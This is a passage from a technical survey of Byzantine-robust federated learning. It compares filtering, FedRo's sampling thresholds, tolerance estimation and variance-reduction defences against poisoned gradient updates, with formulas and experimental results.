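The threshold V is hard to set in practice because it depends on the gradient noise and the heterogeneity, which a server rarely knows, as well as on the number of local steps. Setting V too low discards honest workers with unusual data, and setting it too high lets more of the attack through.

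The filter is also slow. Each pass computes the principal eigenvector and removes at least one vector, so there can be up to C passes. For the 2020 filter, Data and Diggavi give a worst-case running time of order dC²·min(d, C). When the model has more parameters than the sample has workers, that is C² times the running time of a plain average, or a million times for a sample of 1,000. The running time does not depend on the size of the whole population, and Data and Diggavi note in the 2021 version that the same proof would work with faster filters.

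### Why local steps make the proof harder

Standard guarantees for such filters assume that the honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution. In this setting, each worker has its own data, and each vector is a sum of gradients computed at models that drift apart. The main technical result therefore shows that a large group of honest vectors is clustered tightly enough for the filter to work.

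The proof first bounds the noise in one worker's sum of H gradients. It then uses a lemma from the same researchers' *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, which has neither sampling nor local steps: after dropping a small share θ of the honest vectors, the rest have bounded variance around their own expected values, even if those values differ. Finally, it bounds the differences between the expected values, which come from different data and from drift. To limit drift, workers must take small steps, of size at most 1/(8HL), where L is the smoothness constant. The result is

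V = (25H²σ²/(θm))·(1 + 3d/(2C)) + 28H²ζ²

The analyst chooses the safety margin θ. A larger margin lowers V but means the filter can tolerate fewer Byzantine workers, because it requires β + θ ≤ 1/3.

Data and Diggavi require each worker's true gradient to lie within ζ of the population average, whereas most papers use ζ to bound only the average squared distance. The stricter condition allows an arbitrary selection of workers, because the mean gradient of any group is then within ζ of the population average. Their population average includes the Byzantine workers' data, which changes the target gradient by at most δζ/(1 − δ).

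### The convergence theorems

Data and Diggavi count individual gradient steps, but their results are easier to compare with others when T counts rounds, as it does here. With step size 1/(8HL), a μ-strongly convex loss satisfies

E‖x_T − x*‖² ≤ (1 − μ/(16HL))^(HT) · ‖x_0 − x*‖² + (13/μ²)·Γ

The first term shrinks geometrically, by a factor of at most exp(−μ/(16L)) per round. If L is nine times μ, it halves about every 100 rounds. For a non-convex loss, the squared gradient averaged over all HT local steps is at most

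16L·(f(x_0) − f*)/T + (9/2)·Γ

In both bounds the residual error is proportional to Γ, which has four parts. The first two include an unspecified constant:

| Term in Γ | Source | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| ((β + θ)/θ)·(1 + 3d/(2C))·Hσ²/m | Filtering error from gradient noise | Exact local gradients |
| (β + θ)·Hζ² | Filtering error from differences in data | Identical data |
| 11Hσ²/m | Noise in the honest workers' average | Exact local gradients |
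| 36Hζ² | Sampling and drift among workers with different data | Identical data |

Every term in Γ is proportional to H, the number of local steps per round. The terms that shrink with T hardly depend on H, because workers that take more local steps must use smaller steps. Taking ten local steps per round instead of one therefore requires ten times as many gradients for roughly the same guaranteed progress, and makes Γ ten times as large. Based on these bounds alone, one local step would be best. Data and Diggavi note that assuming bounded gradients would permit larger steps and a faster rate, but they reject that assumption because it limits heterogeneity without showing how heterogeneity affects the result.

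A separate theorem covers workers that compute exact gradients on all their data. The noise terms disappear, and Γ becomes 25Hζ² plus a filtering error of order βHζ². If the workers also share the same data, Γ is zero and training converges fully.

With random batches, the theorem can also fail outright, because an unlucky draw may leave no large cluster of honest vectors. The probability of this over T rounds is at most

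T·exp(−θ²(1 − β)C/16)

The bound is useful only for large samples. With a Byzantine share of 10% and the largest permitted margin, keeping the bound below 1% for 1,000 rounds requires sampling about 3,800 workers per round.

Data and Diggavi's experiments used far fewer workers. They trained a network with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, spreading the images over 200 workers so that 80% of each worker's images showed the same digit. Workers took seven local steps between reports, and 12.5% of them were Byzantine. The filter did better than the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and Krum under all six attacks, which included random vectors of normal length, reversed gradients magnified 50 times, and an attack designed against the trimmed mean and Krum. But with 200 workers, the theorem's bound on the failure probability is 62% for one round and exceeds 100% for two,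 so the theorem does not explain these good results. All 200 workers reported every time, so the experiments did not test sampling either.

### A quarter or a third

The two versions differ on how many Byzantine workers the method can withstand. The theorem in the 2020 version requires δ < C/(4n), so the whole population must contain fewer than C/4 Byzantine workers. Data and Diggavi explain in a footnote that the method only needs less than a quarter of each sample to be Byzantine, and that the stricter condition covers the unlikely case in which one sample includes every Byzantine worker. The limit of a quarter comes from that version's filter, developed by Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, which requires three quarters of its inputs to be well behaved.

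The 2021 filter needs only two thirds, and that version states the condition for the sample as β ≤ 1/3 − θ, or β ≤ 1/3 with exact gradients. Later papers that give the limit as one third therefore describe the published conference version correctly. Malinovsky and colleagues state the limit for the worst case, requiring each round to include at least three times as many participants as there are Byzantine workers.

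The worst-case condition is much more demanding. Data and Diggavi consider a server that selects 10,000 devices from a population of ten million, of which one million are malicious, and they put the failure probability below e⁻³⁰ per round. That figure covers only unlucky gradient noise and assumes that about 10% of each sample is malicious. The algorithm permits the server to select devices arbitrarily, in which case a sample could consist entirely of malicious devices. To rule out a sample that is more than a third malicious, the population could include at most 3,333 malicious devices, or 0.03% of the total.

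The gap does no harm in this example, because a random sample of 10,000 will practically never be a third malicious when 10% of the population is malicious. The assumption is unrealistic for small samples. If a server draws four workers from 20, of whom five are Byzantine, about a quarter of rounds violate it. To guarantee that random batches meet it, the server would have to select at least 16 of the 20 workers, which gives up most of the savings from sampling. If more than a third of the whole population is Byzantine, typical samples of any size violate the condition.

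Allouah and colleagues object that the assumption "need not be true in general", and replace it with a condition on the sample size that makes it hold with high probability. Malinovsky and colleagues go further and argue that standard robust methods work under sampling without any changes if Byzantine workers can never form a majority. This fairly describes how Data and Diggavi treat sampling, but it omits their analysis of local steps, which makes up most of their proof.

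### The error without an adversary

Another criticism is that Γ is too large. As Allouah and colleagues point out, an error of order H(σ² + ζ²) remains even when β is set to zero and every worker is honest, whereas ordinary federated averaging can converge fully with suitable step sizes. The constants are also large. With seven local steps, the 36Hζ² term alone adds 1,134ζ² to the non-convex bound, which would allow a final gradient with a norm more than 30 times ζ.

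Data and Diggavi call the heterogeneity term inevitable when there are Byzantine workers. Some error of this kind is unavoidable, but it should shrink as the number of Byzantine workers falls. Shi and colleagues list the Byzantine error of Data and Diggavi's filtering approach on non-convex losses as order √(1 + δ)·ζ, compared with a lower bound of order √δ·ζ. If 1% of workers are Byzantine, the first is about ten times the second, ignoring constants.

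Identical data (ζ = 0) do not remove the whole error either, because the noise terms remain and smaller steps do not reduce them in this bound. When the model has many more parameters than the sample has workers, these terms are of order Hσ²d/(mC), the form Data and Diggavi give in their conference slides. In the digit experiment, d/C is about 100, which nearly cancels the noise reduction from using batches of 128 images.

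The growth with H comes largely from the proof. Data and Diggavi bound the variance of a sum of H gradients by H²σ²/m, as though the noise in successive batches always pointed the same way. The noise in fresh batches partly cancels, so with small steps the variance is closer to Hσ²/m. The proof also compares the filter's error over the whole round with the progress from the last local step alone, although all H steps contribute. Allouah and colleagues' bound for ordinary robust aggregators avoids this growth. It has a noise term that never vanishes, but that term falls as H rises.

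## Robust federated averaging with a large enough sample

Data and Diggavi made an assumption about each sample. Allouah and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead calculate how many workers the server must draw so that, with a probability the designer chooses in advance, the number of Byzantine workers in the sample stays within the aggregator's tolerance b̂ in every round.

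FedRo (federated robust averaging) is federated averaging with a robust aggregator in place of the average. Each of the C sampled workers takes H local steps of size γ_c, using one random example per step, and the server uses step size γ_s. The analysis of FedRo covers any aggregator with a finite coefficient κ for C inputs, b̂ of them Byzantine, whereas Data and Diggavi's analysis covers one particular filter.

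### How large the sample must be

Let X be the number of Byzantine workers in one sample. For any share a above δ, the hypergeometric distribution satisfies

P(X ≥ aC) ≤ exp(−C·D(a, δ)), with D(a, δ) = a·ln(a/δ) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − δ))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability a and the other with probability δ. It is zero when a = δ and grows as a moves away from δ. When a = ½, the inequality is the Chernoff bound for Byzantine majorities.

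All T rounds have to be safe. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, an inequality known as the union bound. Setting a = b̂/C and allowing a total failure probability of η gives T·exp(−C·D(b̂/C, δ)) ≤ η, or

C ≥ ln(T/η) / D(b̂/C, δ)

This is FedRo's condition on the sample, together with δ < b̂/C < ½. It is awkward to use because b̂ appears on the right and its permitted range depends on C. Allouah and colleagues therefore derive a simpler threshold. A suitable b̂ exists whenever C is at least

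C_th = ⌈ln(4T/η) / D(½, δ)⌉ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding up. The 4 and the 2 allow for the fact that b̂ must be a whole number strictly below half the sample.

With δ = 0.1, D(½, 0.1) = ½·ln(1/0.36) = 0.511. For 500 rounds and a success probability of 0.99, ln(4 × 500/0.01) = 12.21. Dividing 12.21 by 0.511 gives 23.9, which rounds up to 24, and adding 2 gives a threshold of C = 26 workers per round. For 1,500 rounds, the logarithm is 13.30 and the ratio is 26.05, so the threshold is C = 27 + 2 = 29. Tripling the number of rounds T raises the threshold by only three workers per round because the threshold grows logarithmically with T.

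The adversarial fraction matters far more. The table gives the threshold for 500 rounds and a success probability of 0.99, and a second threshold explained below.

| Adversarial fraction δ | Threshold for convergence | Threshold for order-optimal error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3,664 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

If a threshold exceeds n, the server samples every worker. Apart from that cap, the thresholds don't depend on the population size, so 57 workers per round are enough at δ = 20% whether the system has a thousand workers or a billion.

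The threshold is higher than necessary, especially in small systems. If 15 of 150 workers are Byzantine and the server samples 15 per round, the exact hypergeometric probability that the sample contains more than a tolerated seven Byzantine workers at least once in 500 rounds is only 0.3%. In the system of 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, the formula gives a sample size of 76 for 100 rounds, so the server would have to contact everyone. But a sample of 11 with a tolerance of five is always safe, because only five workers are Byzantine.

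Allouah and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose that δ is fixed, the population is large, η is at most ½, and

C < ln(T/(3η)) / (D(½, δ) + 2) − 1

Then, for every tolerance below C/2, the chance of exceeding it in at least one round is greater than η. For a fixed δ, both this limit and C_th grow in proportion to ln(T/η), so a better choice of b̂ could reduce the required sample size by at most a constant factor, though that factor can be large. At δ = 10% and 500 rounds, the converse rules out only samples of one or two workers, while the positive result requires 26. In a very large population, the smallest sufficient sample, calculated from the exact probabilities, is 17.

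### Choosing the tolerance

For a given C, the server should use the smallest b̂ that satisfies the condition, because a higher tolerance makes the aggregator less accurate. A binary search finds it in about log C steps. In experiments with δ = 0.1, Allouah and colleagues use b̂ = 11 for C = 26 and b̂ = 13 for C = 29. The condition as printed gives 12 and 14 because it bounds the chance of drawing b̂ or more Byzantine workers. The guarantee fails only if the server draws at least b̂ + 1, so the lower values are also safe.

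These tolerances are close to half the sample, which increases the residual error. The paper treats this error as proportional to b̂/C, but this requires an aggregator whose κ is of order b̂/C. For a sample, κ is at least b̂/(C − 2b̂), which is of order b̂/C only when b̂ is well below C/2. For b̂ = 11 and C = 26, b̂/C is 0.42 but κ is at least 2.75. The coefficient that Allouah and colleagues prove for the trimmed mean in *Fixing by Mixing* is about 62 at these values.

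The next table shows how larger samples help. It assumes a very large population, δ = 10%, 500 rounds and a success probability of 0.99, and uses the smallest tolerance the bound permits.

| Sample size C | Tolerance b̂ | b̂/C | Lowest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 11 | 42% | 2.75 |
| 50 | 17 | 34% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 26 | 26% | 0.54 |
| 369 | 66 | 18% | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 146 | 15% | 0.21 |

As the sample grows, its Byzantine share varies less from round to round, so the tolerance can move closer to the expected average of 10%. The tolerance can never go below 10%, and κ can never go below 0.125. Raising C from 26 to 100 cuts the lowest possible κ by four fifths, but raising C from 369 to 1,000 cuts it by only a quarter. Allouah and colleagues call this the diminishing return of FedRo. By contrast, the leading error term of federated averaging without Byzantine workers is typically of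 order 1/√(CT), which keeps falling as C grows.

They mark the point of saturation with the second threshold:

C_opt = ⌈max{1/(½ − δ)², 3/δ} · ln(4T/η)⌉ + 2

When the sample is at least this large, b̂/C is at most a constant multiple of δ, which matches the order of the known lower bound on the error. For δ below 1/8, the proof sets the tolerance b̂ at about twice the expected number of Byzantine workers. Because D(2δ, δ) exceeds δ/3, a sample of (3/δ)·ln(T/η) is enough to make this tolerance safe. After rounding, b̂/C is at most 7δ/3.

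When δ is at least one eighth, the proof relies only on b̂/C < ½ ≤ 4δ, which gives little information about κ. At δ = 20%, the second threshold is 186 and the smallest tolerance the bound permits is 64. The lowest possible κ is then 1.10, more than three times the 0.33 that full participation would allow.

The second threshold often exceeds n, the total number of workers, so no sample can meet it. When δ is below about 23%, the term 3/δ is the larger of the two, and since δ = B/n, the threshold is roughly 3n·ln(4T/η)/B. This exceeds n whenever B is below 3·ln(4T/η). For 500 rounds and a success probability of 0.99, that happens whenever there are 36 or fewer Byzantine workers, however large the population is. The threshold also exceeds n when δ is too close to one half. With 1,000 workers, it is below n only when δ is between about 4% and 39%.

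### The convergence theorem

The theorem covers smooth non-convex losses. It requires step sizes with γ_c ≤ 1/(16LH) and γ_cγ_s ≤ 1/(36LH). Write F₀ for f(x_0) − f*, and r for 1 − (C − b̂)/(n − B), roughly the share of honest workers that a round leaves out. With probability at least 1 − η, no round exceeds the tolerance, and given that, the average of E‖∇f(x_t)‖² over the T rounds is at most the sum of four terms:

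| Term | Source |
|---|---|
| 5F₀/(THγ_cγ_s) | Distance still to travel from the starting model |
| (20LHγ_cγ_s/C)·(σ²/H + 6rζ²) | Random batches and the random choice of workers |
| (10/3)·γ_c²L²(H − 1)·(σ² + 4Hζ²) | Drift of honest workers during local steps |
| 165κ·(σ²/H + 6ζ²) | Byzantine workers |

The first three terms resemble terms in analyses of ordinary federated averaging. The second shrinks as the server samples more workers, and its heterogeneity component nearly disappears when almost every honest worker takes part. The third is zero when H = 1. Larger steps reduce the first term and increase the next two. With γ_s = 1 and a suitable γ_c, these terms together fall to zero as T grows, at rates of 1/√(CT), 1/T^(2/3) and 1/T.

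The fourth term is the residual error, whose heterogeneity part is unavoidable in order of magnitude. The noise part remains because FedRo does not reduce gradient noise across rounds, and rarely selected workers have few recent gradients to reuse.

If there are no Byzantine workers and the server sets b̂ = 0, the aggregator can be the plain average with κ = 0. The residual then disappears, which is the main advantage over Data and Diggavi's bound. But the constants are large. At C = 26 and b̂ = 11, the heterogeneity term is more than 2,700ζ² even with an ideal aggregator, while the corresponding part of Data and Diggavi's bound is 1,134ζ² with seven local steps. FedRo's guarantee is better when κ is small, which requires samples well above the first threshold.

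### Why more local steps reduce the residual

An honest worker's report, divided by −Hγ_c, is the average of the H stochastic gradients the worker computed. Each gradient has fresh noise, so the noise in the average has a variance of about σ²/H. The worker's model changes between gradients, but the limit on γ_c shrinks each step as H grows, which keeps the total drift small. Allouah and colleagues prove that the honest reports, scaled this way, have a variance around their mean of at most 3σ²/H + 18ζ². The aggregator's squared error is at most κ times this variance. The rest of the proof multiplies the error bound by 55, which gives the term 165κ(σ²/H + 6ζ²).

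Less noisy reports make it harder for attackers to hide, but reducing the noise further helps little once heterogeneity dominates. If σ² = 10 and ζ² = 1, going from one local step to ten reduces σ²/H + 6ζ² from 16 to 7, but going from ten to 100 only reduces it to 6.1.

The gain comes from using H times as many gradients per round. A worker that computed H gradients at the received model and averaged them would reduce the noise by the same factor, without drift. The bound also does not guarantee faster progress with more local steps, because the product Hγ_cγ_s in its first term cannot exceed 1/(36L) for any H.

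### Experiments with 150 workers

Allouah and colleagues tested FedRo on two image tasks with 150 workers each. They split FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, unevenly among the workers, and spread CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, uniformly. They used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean as the aggregator. In theory the trimmed mean does not need the mixing step, but in practice mixing helps a great deal. In their earlier experiments, with four Byzantine workers among 17 and very uneven digit data, mixing raised the trimmed mean's worst accuracy across five attacks from 27% to 79%.

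The first FedRo experiment varied the sample size from 1 to 56 workers per round to find the smallest that works. Each model was trained on FEMNIST for 500 rounds, with 30 Byzantine workers and a tolerance of about half the sample. Training failed with fewer than 30 workers per round. The theoretical threshold for this setting is 57, so FedRo worked with samples smaller than the theorem covers.

The failure was partly built into the simulation. When the number of Byzantine workers in the sample was within the tolerance, they reversed the sign of their updates. When it exceeded the tolerance, the simulation set every model parameter to zero. This kind of network cannot recover from that, because when all its weights are zero, only the output layer's biases receive a gradient. The experiment therefore largely measures how often the tolerance is exceeded. With 21 workers and the tolerance of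 nine listed in the paper's appendix, the chance of at least one such round in 500 is about 61%. With 26 workers and a tolerance of 12, it is about 6%, so excess Byzantine workers alone do not easily explain a failure at that size.

The second experiment used the sample sizes checked above, 26 on FEMNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10, with 15 Byzantine workers. The four attacks were sign flipping, mimic, "fall of empires" and "a little is enough". "Fall of empires" sends vectors that point in the opposite direction to the honest mean. "A little is enough" sends the honest mean shifted by an amount that fits within the honest workers' spread.

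On FEMNIST, the exact probability that any of the 500 rounds had more Byzantine workers than the aggregator tolerates is about one in 100,000. These runs therefore test the aggregator only in rounds with an honest majority.

The third experiment varied the number of local steps from 5 to 35, with γ_c proportional to 1/H as in the theory. More local steps raised accuracy under the stronger attacks, in line with the σ²/H term. Runs with 35 steps also computed seven times as many gradients per round as runs with five, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. The FEMNIST runs had 30 Byzantine workers but sampled 26 workers per round, fewer than half of the 57 that the theory requires. With the earlier tolerance of 11, the exact chance that at least one sample in 500 rounds contains more Byzantine workers than the tolerance is 31%.

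The same figure shows the effect of underestimating the number of Byzantine workers. If the server is set up for 15 and there are really 30, the probability of failure rises from one in 100,000 to almost one in three.

### Misjudging the number of Byzantine workers

FedRo needs an upper limit on δ, but servers rarely know how many workers are Byzantine. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses the effects of overestimating and underestimating this number. It considers full participation, where the tolerance b̂ is an estimate of B.

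Underestimating the number of Byzantine workers can make training diverge. Suppose that B of the n workers are Byzantine and send 1, the honest workers send 0, and the server uses a trimmed mean that drops b̂ values at each end. If b̂ is less than B, some of the ones survive, and the result is (B − b̂)/(n − 2b̂). The honest inputs have no variance, so a robust rule would have to return exactly 0. The attackers can drive the model to infinity by sending ever larger values, even on the loss w²/2, which satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition.

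Overestimation is safe but costs accuracy. An aggregator that tolerates b̂ Byzantine inputs must return the common value whenever n − b̂ inputs are identical, because the other b̂ might all be malicious. If those b̂ workers are in fact honest and merely have unusual data, the rule ignores them. Chen and colleagues use this example to prove that, with B Byzantine workers actually present,

κ ≥ b̂/(n − B − b̂)

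Nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum comes within a factor of 84 of this limit. Multiplying the limit by ζ² gives a lower bound on the squared gradient that robust federated averaging can guarantee in the long run. Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the same bound divided by 2μ applies to the excess loss. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, had found the same pattern in the special case of no Byzantine workers, where a rule's worst-case error grows with the number of attackers it can withstand.

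Chen and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and a trimmed mean. The Byzantine workers sent random noise, and the table shows some of the resulting accuracies. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Tolerance b̂ | No Byzantine workers, very uneven data | Four Byzantine workers, very uneven data | Four Byzantine workers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
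| 3 | 51.9% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

When data differed greatly across workers, setting the tolerance one too low reduced accuracy by 43 percentage points, while setting it one too high reduced it by about five. Overestimation did little harm when workers had similar data. If the right value is uncertain, the tolerance should therefore be set too high rather than too low.

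These results matter for FedRo because it is designed to overestimate the number of Byzantine workers in most rounds. A sample of 26 from a population that is 10% Byzantine usually contains two or three Byzantine workers, but the tolerance has to be 11 to cover the worst of 500 rounds. In a round with three, the lowest possible κ is 11/12, or 0.92. If the number were known and the tolerance set to three, κ could be as low as 0.15. FedRo therefore has a several times larger worst-case error in ordinary rounds in exchange for protection in the rare rounds with many more Byzantine workers.

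*Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Momentum Screening, which would avoid this dilemma because its settings do not depend on the number of Byzantine workers, so it needs no estimate. Its error is of order δ²ζ_max², where ζ_max is a uniform bound on how much honest gradients differ, which is stricter than the usual bound on the average difference.

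### When a round exceeds the tolerance

FedRo has no protection in a round with more than b̂ Byzantine workers. The server cannot detect such a round, does not limit the length of the update, and keeps no earlier reports to compare with new ones. The theorem holds with probability 1 − η because it excludes runs that contain such a round. In the excluded runs the gradient may be arbitrarily large, so FedRo has no finite bound on the expected gradient over all runs.

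Otsuka and colleagues criticise FedRo for this gap, and for requiring participation rates that are too high for efficient communication. How much the second criticism matters depends on the size of the system. Sampling 57 workers out of 150 loses much of the reduction in communication that partial participation provides, but 57 phones out of a million are a negligible share. When the adversarial fraction is near one half, the sample has to be large in any system. At 45%, the threshold for 500 rounds is about 2,400 workers.

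Allouah and colleagues conclude from their converse that any algorithm that samples too few workers uniformly will fail with non-negligible probability. However, they prove only that, with small samples, some round will probably include more Byzantine workers than the algorithm tolerates. Such a round makes the algorithm fail only if one bad round can ruin the model. A server that caps the length of its updates can withstand such rounds, although Allouah and colleagues object that the clipping method of Malinovsky and colleagues has a larger residual error as a result.

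## Adversaries hidden in gradient noise, and variance reduction as the remedy

A large enough sample keeps Byzantine workers in the minority, but FedRo's error bound still contains a noise term that does not shrink with more training. This problem also exists when every worker takes part in every round, and researchers first solved it in that simpler setting. Because honest gradients are noisy, an attacker can do damage by sending values that an honest worker might have sent.

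### A bias that fits inside the noise

Suppose a tenth of the workers report 3.16 in some round and the rest report 0. The honest gradient may be exactly 0, with attackers sending the 3.16. Or there may be no attackers, and each worker's gradient is noisy, equal to 3.16 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 0.316 and the variance is 0.9. The reports are the same in both cases, so an aggregation rule must return the same estimate, which is wrong by at least 0.158 in one of them, no matter how many workers there are.

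With gradient noise σ² and adversarial fraction δ, the same construction uses reports of size σ/√δ and produces a bias of order σ√δ. The squared bias, of order δσ², matches the lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for every aggregator, up to a constant factor. Honest noise changes direction from round to round and largely averages out, but attackers can push the same way every time. On the loss (μ/2)x², a constant bias of σ√δ makes training settle at a distance of σ√δ/μ from the minimum at 0, where the excess loss is δσ²/(2μ).

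*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) turned this weakness into a practical attack, which Allouah and colleagues later used to test FedRo. The attackers estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates to decide how far to shift each coordinate. Some honest values are further from the mean than the malicious ones, so a median or trimmed mean can treat the malicious values as central. Krum is also vulnerable because, when there are many dimensions, every honest vector has a few extreme coordinates, while the malicious one is only slightly off in each. If all workers draw their data from the same distribution, the attackers can make their estimates without seeing any honest updates. With 20% of the workers corrupt, the attack reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 image classifier by 50%.

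Noise, like differences in data, can make robust rules fail even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on digit images in which each class was half as common as the one before, with one image per batch. Median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes.

### Memory and worker momentum

Over several rounds, it is easy to tell whether the reports of 3.16 come from gradient noise or an attack. With noise alone, each worker reports 3.16 about a tenth of the time, whereas in an attack the same workers report it in every round. The probability that an honest worker reports it ten rounds in a row is one in ten billion.

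Many robust methods discard this information. Karimireddy and colleagues call an algorithm permutation-invariant if shuffling the gradients among the workers, separately in each round, leaves its output unchanged. Any method that uses only the current round's reports has this property, whether it aggregates them with Krum, a median or a trimmed mean. For every such algorithm, they constructed a μ-strongly convex problem on which the expected excess loss after T rounds is at least of order δσ²/μ. The proof needs at least 4(1 + log T) Byzantine workers, but the bound does not fall as T grows. Using past rounds also requires the set of Byzantine workers to stay fixed, because otherwise a worker's earlier gradients would reveal nothing about whether it is Byzantine now.

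Their remedy leaves the server's work unchanged and gives each worker a memory. Worker i keeps a vector v_i, updates it with its latest gradient g_i, and reports v_i instead of g_i:

v_i ← (1 − α)·v_i + α·g_i

This is momentum, with α as the weight of the newest gradient. Averaging reduces the variance of the noise in honest workers' gradients from σ² to ασ²/(2 − α). For α = 0.1, the variance falls to 5.3% of σ², and the bias that attackers can hide in the noise falls to about 23% of its former size. Averaging does not shrink a malicious shift that is the same in every round, so the shift now stands out from the noise.

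A smaller α reduces noise, but the average contains more gradients from outdated models. Karimireddy and colleagues balance the two effects by setting α = 8Lγ and reducing both α and the step size γ for longer runs. This produces the noise term of order 1/√T in the bound for momentum.

A correction for the outdated gradients improves the rate to 1/T^(2/3). The worker computes a second gradient on the same batch at the previous model, which shows how far the gradient has changed, and adjusts its old average accordingly:

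v_i ← g_i(x_{t+1}) + (1 − α)·(v_i − g_i(x_t))

Karimireddy and colleagues tested ordinary momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five were Byzantine in most runs, and 11 in the runs with the "fall of empires" attack. Momentum generally helped all five aggregators, especially against "fall of empires" and "a little is enough", the two attacks designed to hide in the noise. Centered clipping gave the best results in almost every test.

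### Byrd-SAGA: correcting each gradient with a stored one

For a fixed α, momentum reduces the noise by a constant factor. Variance reduction can remove it altogether if each worker has a fixed set of J training examples, because the exact gradient is then an average that the worker can compute or track. Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, were the first to use this idea against Byzantine workers. Their method, Byrd-SAGA, adds a robust aggregator to an existing algorithm called SAGA. Each honest worker stores the most recent gradient it has computed for every one of its examples. In each round:

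1. The worker picks one example at random and computes its gradient at the current model.
2. It subtracts the stored gradient for that example and adds the average of all its stored gradients.
3. It reports the result and stores the new gradient in place of the old one.
4. The server takes the geometric median of the reports and steps against it.

A worker with two examples whose current gradients are 5 and −3 has a true gradient of 1. With plain stochastic gradient descent, it reports either 5 or −3, with a variance of 16. If the stored gradients, from a slightly older model, are 5.1 and −2.8, their average is 1.15. With variance reduction, the worker then reports either 5 − 5.1 + 1.15 = 1.05 or −3 + 2.8 + 1.15 = 0.95. The mean is still 1, but the variance falls to 0.0025. As the model converges, the stored gradients become more accurate and the remaining noise goes to zero.

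Wu and colleagues show that the squared error of the geometric median is at most ν times the sum of the honest noise and the heterogeneity, where

ν = ((2 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ))²

This factor is 7.1 when a fifth of the workers are Byzantine and 36 when two fifths are. For a μ-strongly convex loss and a small enough step size, the expected squared distance to the optimum shrinks geometrically until it reaches a residual of

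10νζ²/μ²

With plain stochastic gradients, the same aggregator leaves a residual of 4ν(σ² + ζ²)/μ². Byrd-SAGA's residual has no σ² term, so it is zero if all honest workers hold the same data. Its constant is larger, however, so Byrd-SAGA has the better bound only when σ² exceeds 1.5ζ².

The theorem guarantees only very slow convergence, because its step size is proportional to 1/J². If 20 of 70 workers are Byzantine, each honest worker has 1,000 examples, and L is ten times μ, the theorem needs about four billion rounds to guarantee that the shrinking part of the error halves. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the proof technique for SAGA, which relies on unbiased gradient estimates. All known robust rules, including the geometric median, are biased even without attackers.

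In practice Byrd-SAGA was much faster than that. Wu and colleagues ran it with 50 honest and 20 Byzantine workers. On one logistic regression task, the variance of the honest reports was of order 0.001 with Byrd-SAGA, compared with 0.01 for batches of 50 examples and 0.1 for single examples. They also trained a small neural network, which the theorem does not cover, to recognise handwritten digits. The table gives its accuracy after 15,000 rounds. Every run used the geometric median as the aggregator.

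| Attack | Single examples | Batches of 50 | Byrd-SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Random noise around the honest mean | 92.5% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Honest mean reversed and tripled | 0.03% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| Vectors that cancel the honest sum | 26.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |

Large batches did about as well as Byrd-SAGA overall but needed 50 times as many gradients per round. None of the three attacks is tuned to stay within the spread of honest workers' gradients, so the experiment does not test the defence against the kind of attack that most motivates it.

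### Byz-VR-MARINA: sending gradient differences

Gorbunov and colleagues replaced SAGA with an estimator that tolerates biased aggregation better and does not need a table of stored gradients. In their method, Byz-VR-MARINA, the server keeps an estimate g_t of the full gradient. A round runs as follows:

1. The server tosses a coin that lands heads with probability p, and sends the result to all workers together with g_t.
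2. Everyone computes the new model, x_{t+1} = x_t − γg_t.
3. On heads, each honest worker reports its exact gradient at x_{t+1}, computed on all J of its examples.
4. On tails, each honest worker draws a batch of m examples, computes the batch gradient at both x_{t+1} and x_t, and reports the difference. The server adds g_t to every report.
5. The server applies a robust aggregator and uses the output as g_{t+1}.

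All workers share one coin, so the aggregator never compares exact gradients with noisy differences. Workers can also compress the differences to save bandwidth.

The noise in the differences shrinks with the step length. Suppose that the loss on each single example is ℓ-smooth. Moving from x_t to x_{t+1} can then change the gradient of any one example by at most

ℓ·‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖ = ℓγ·‖g_t‖

The average of m such changes, drawn independently, has a variance of at most ℓ²γ²‖g_t‖²/m. The server adds the same g_t to every report, which has no effect on the distances between them. For two honest workers with identical data, the expected squared distance is therefore at most 2ℓ²γ²‖g_t‖²/m, and a robust aggregator has a squared error of at most

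2cδℓ²γ²·‖g_t‖²/m

This error falls by a factor of 10,000 when ‖g_t‖ falls from 1 to 0.01, so attackers have less noise to hide in. With raw gradients, it would stay at 2cδσ² throughout training. If the workers' data differ, their true gradients also change by different amounts, but those amounts are at most proportional to the step length, so heterogeneity has its full effect only when the workers send exact gradients.

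Errors can still build up, because each new estimate starts from the previous one and inherits whatever the attackers added to it. Exact gradients clear out these inherited errors. Let e_t be the expected squared error of g_t. Gorbunov and colleagues prove that

e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − p/2)·e_t + 12cδζ² + (a multiple of the squared step length)

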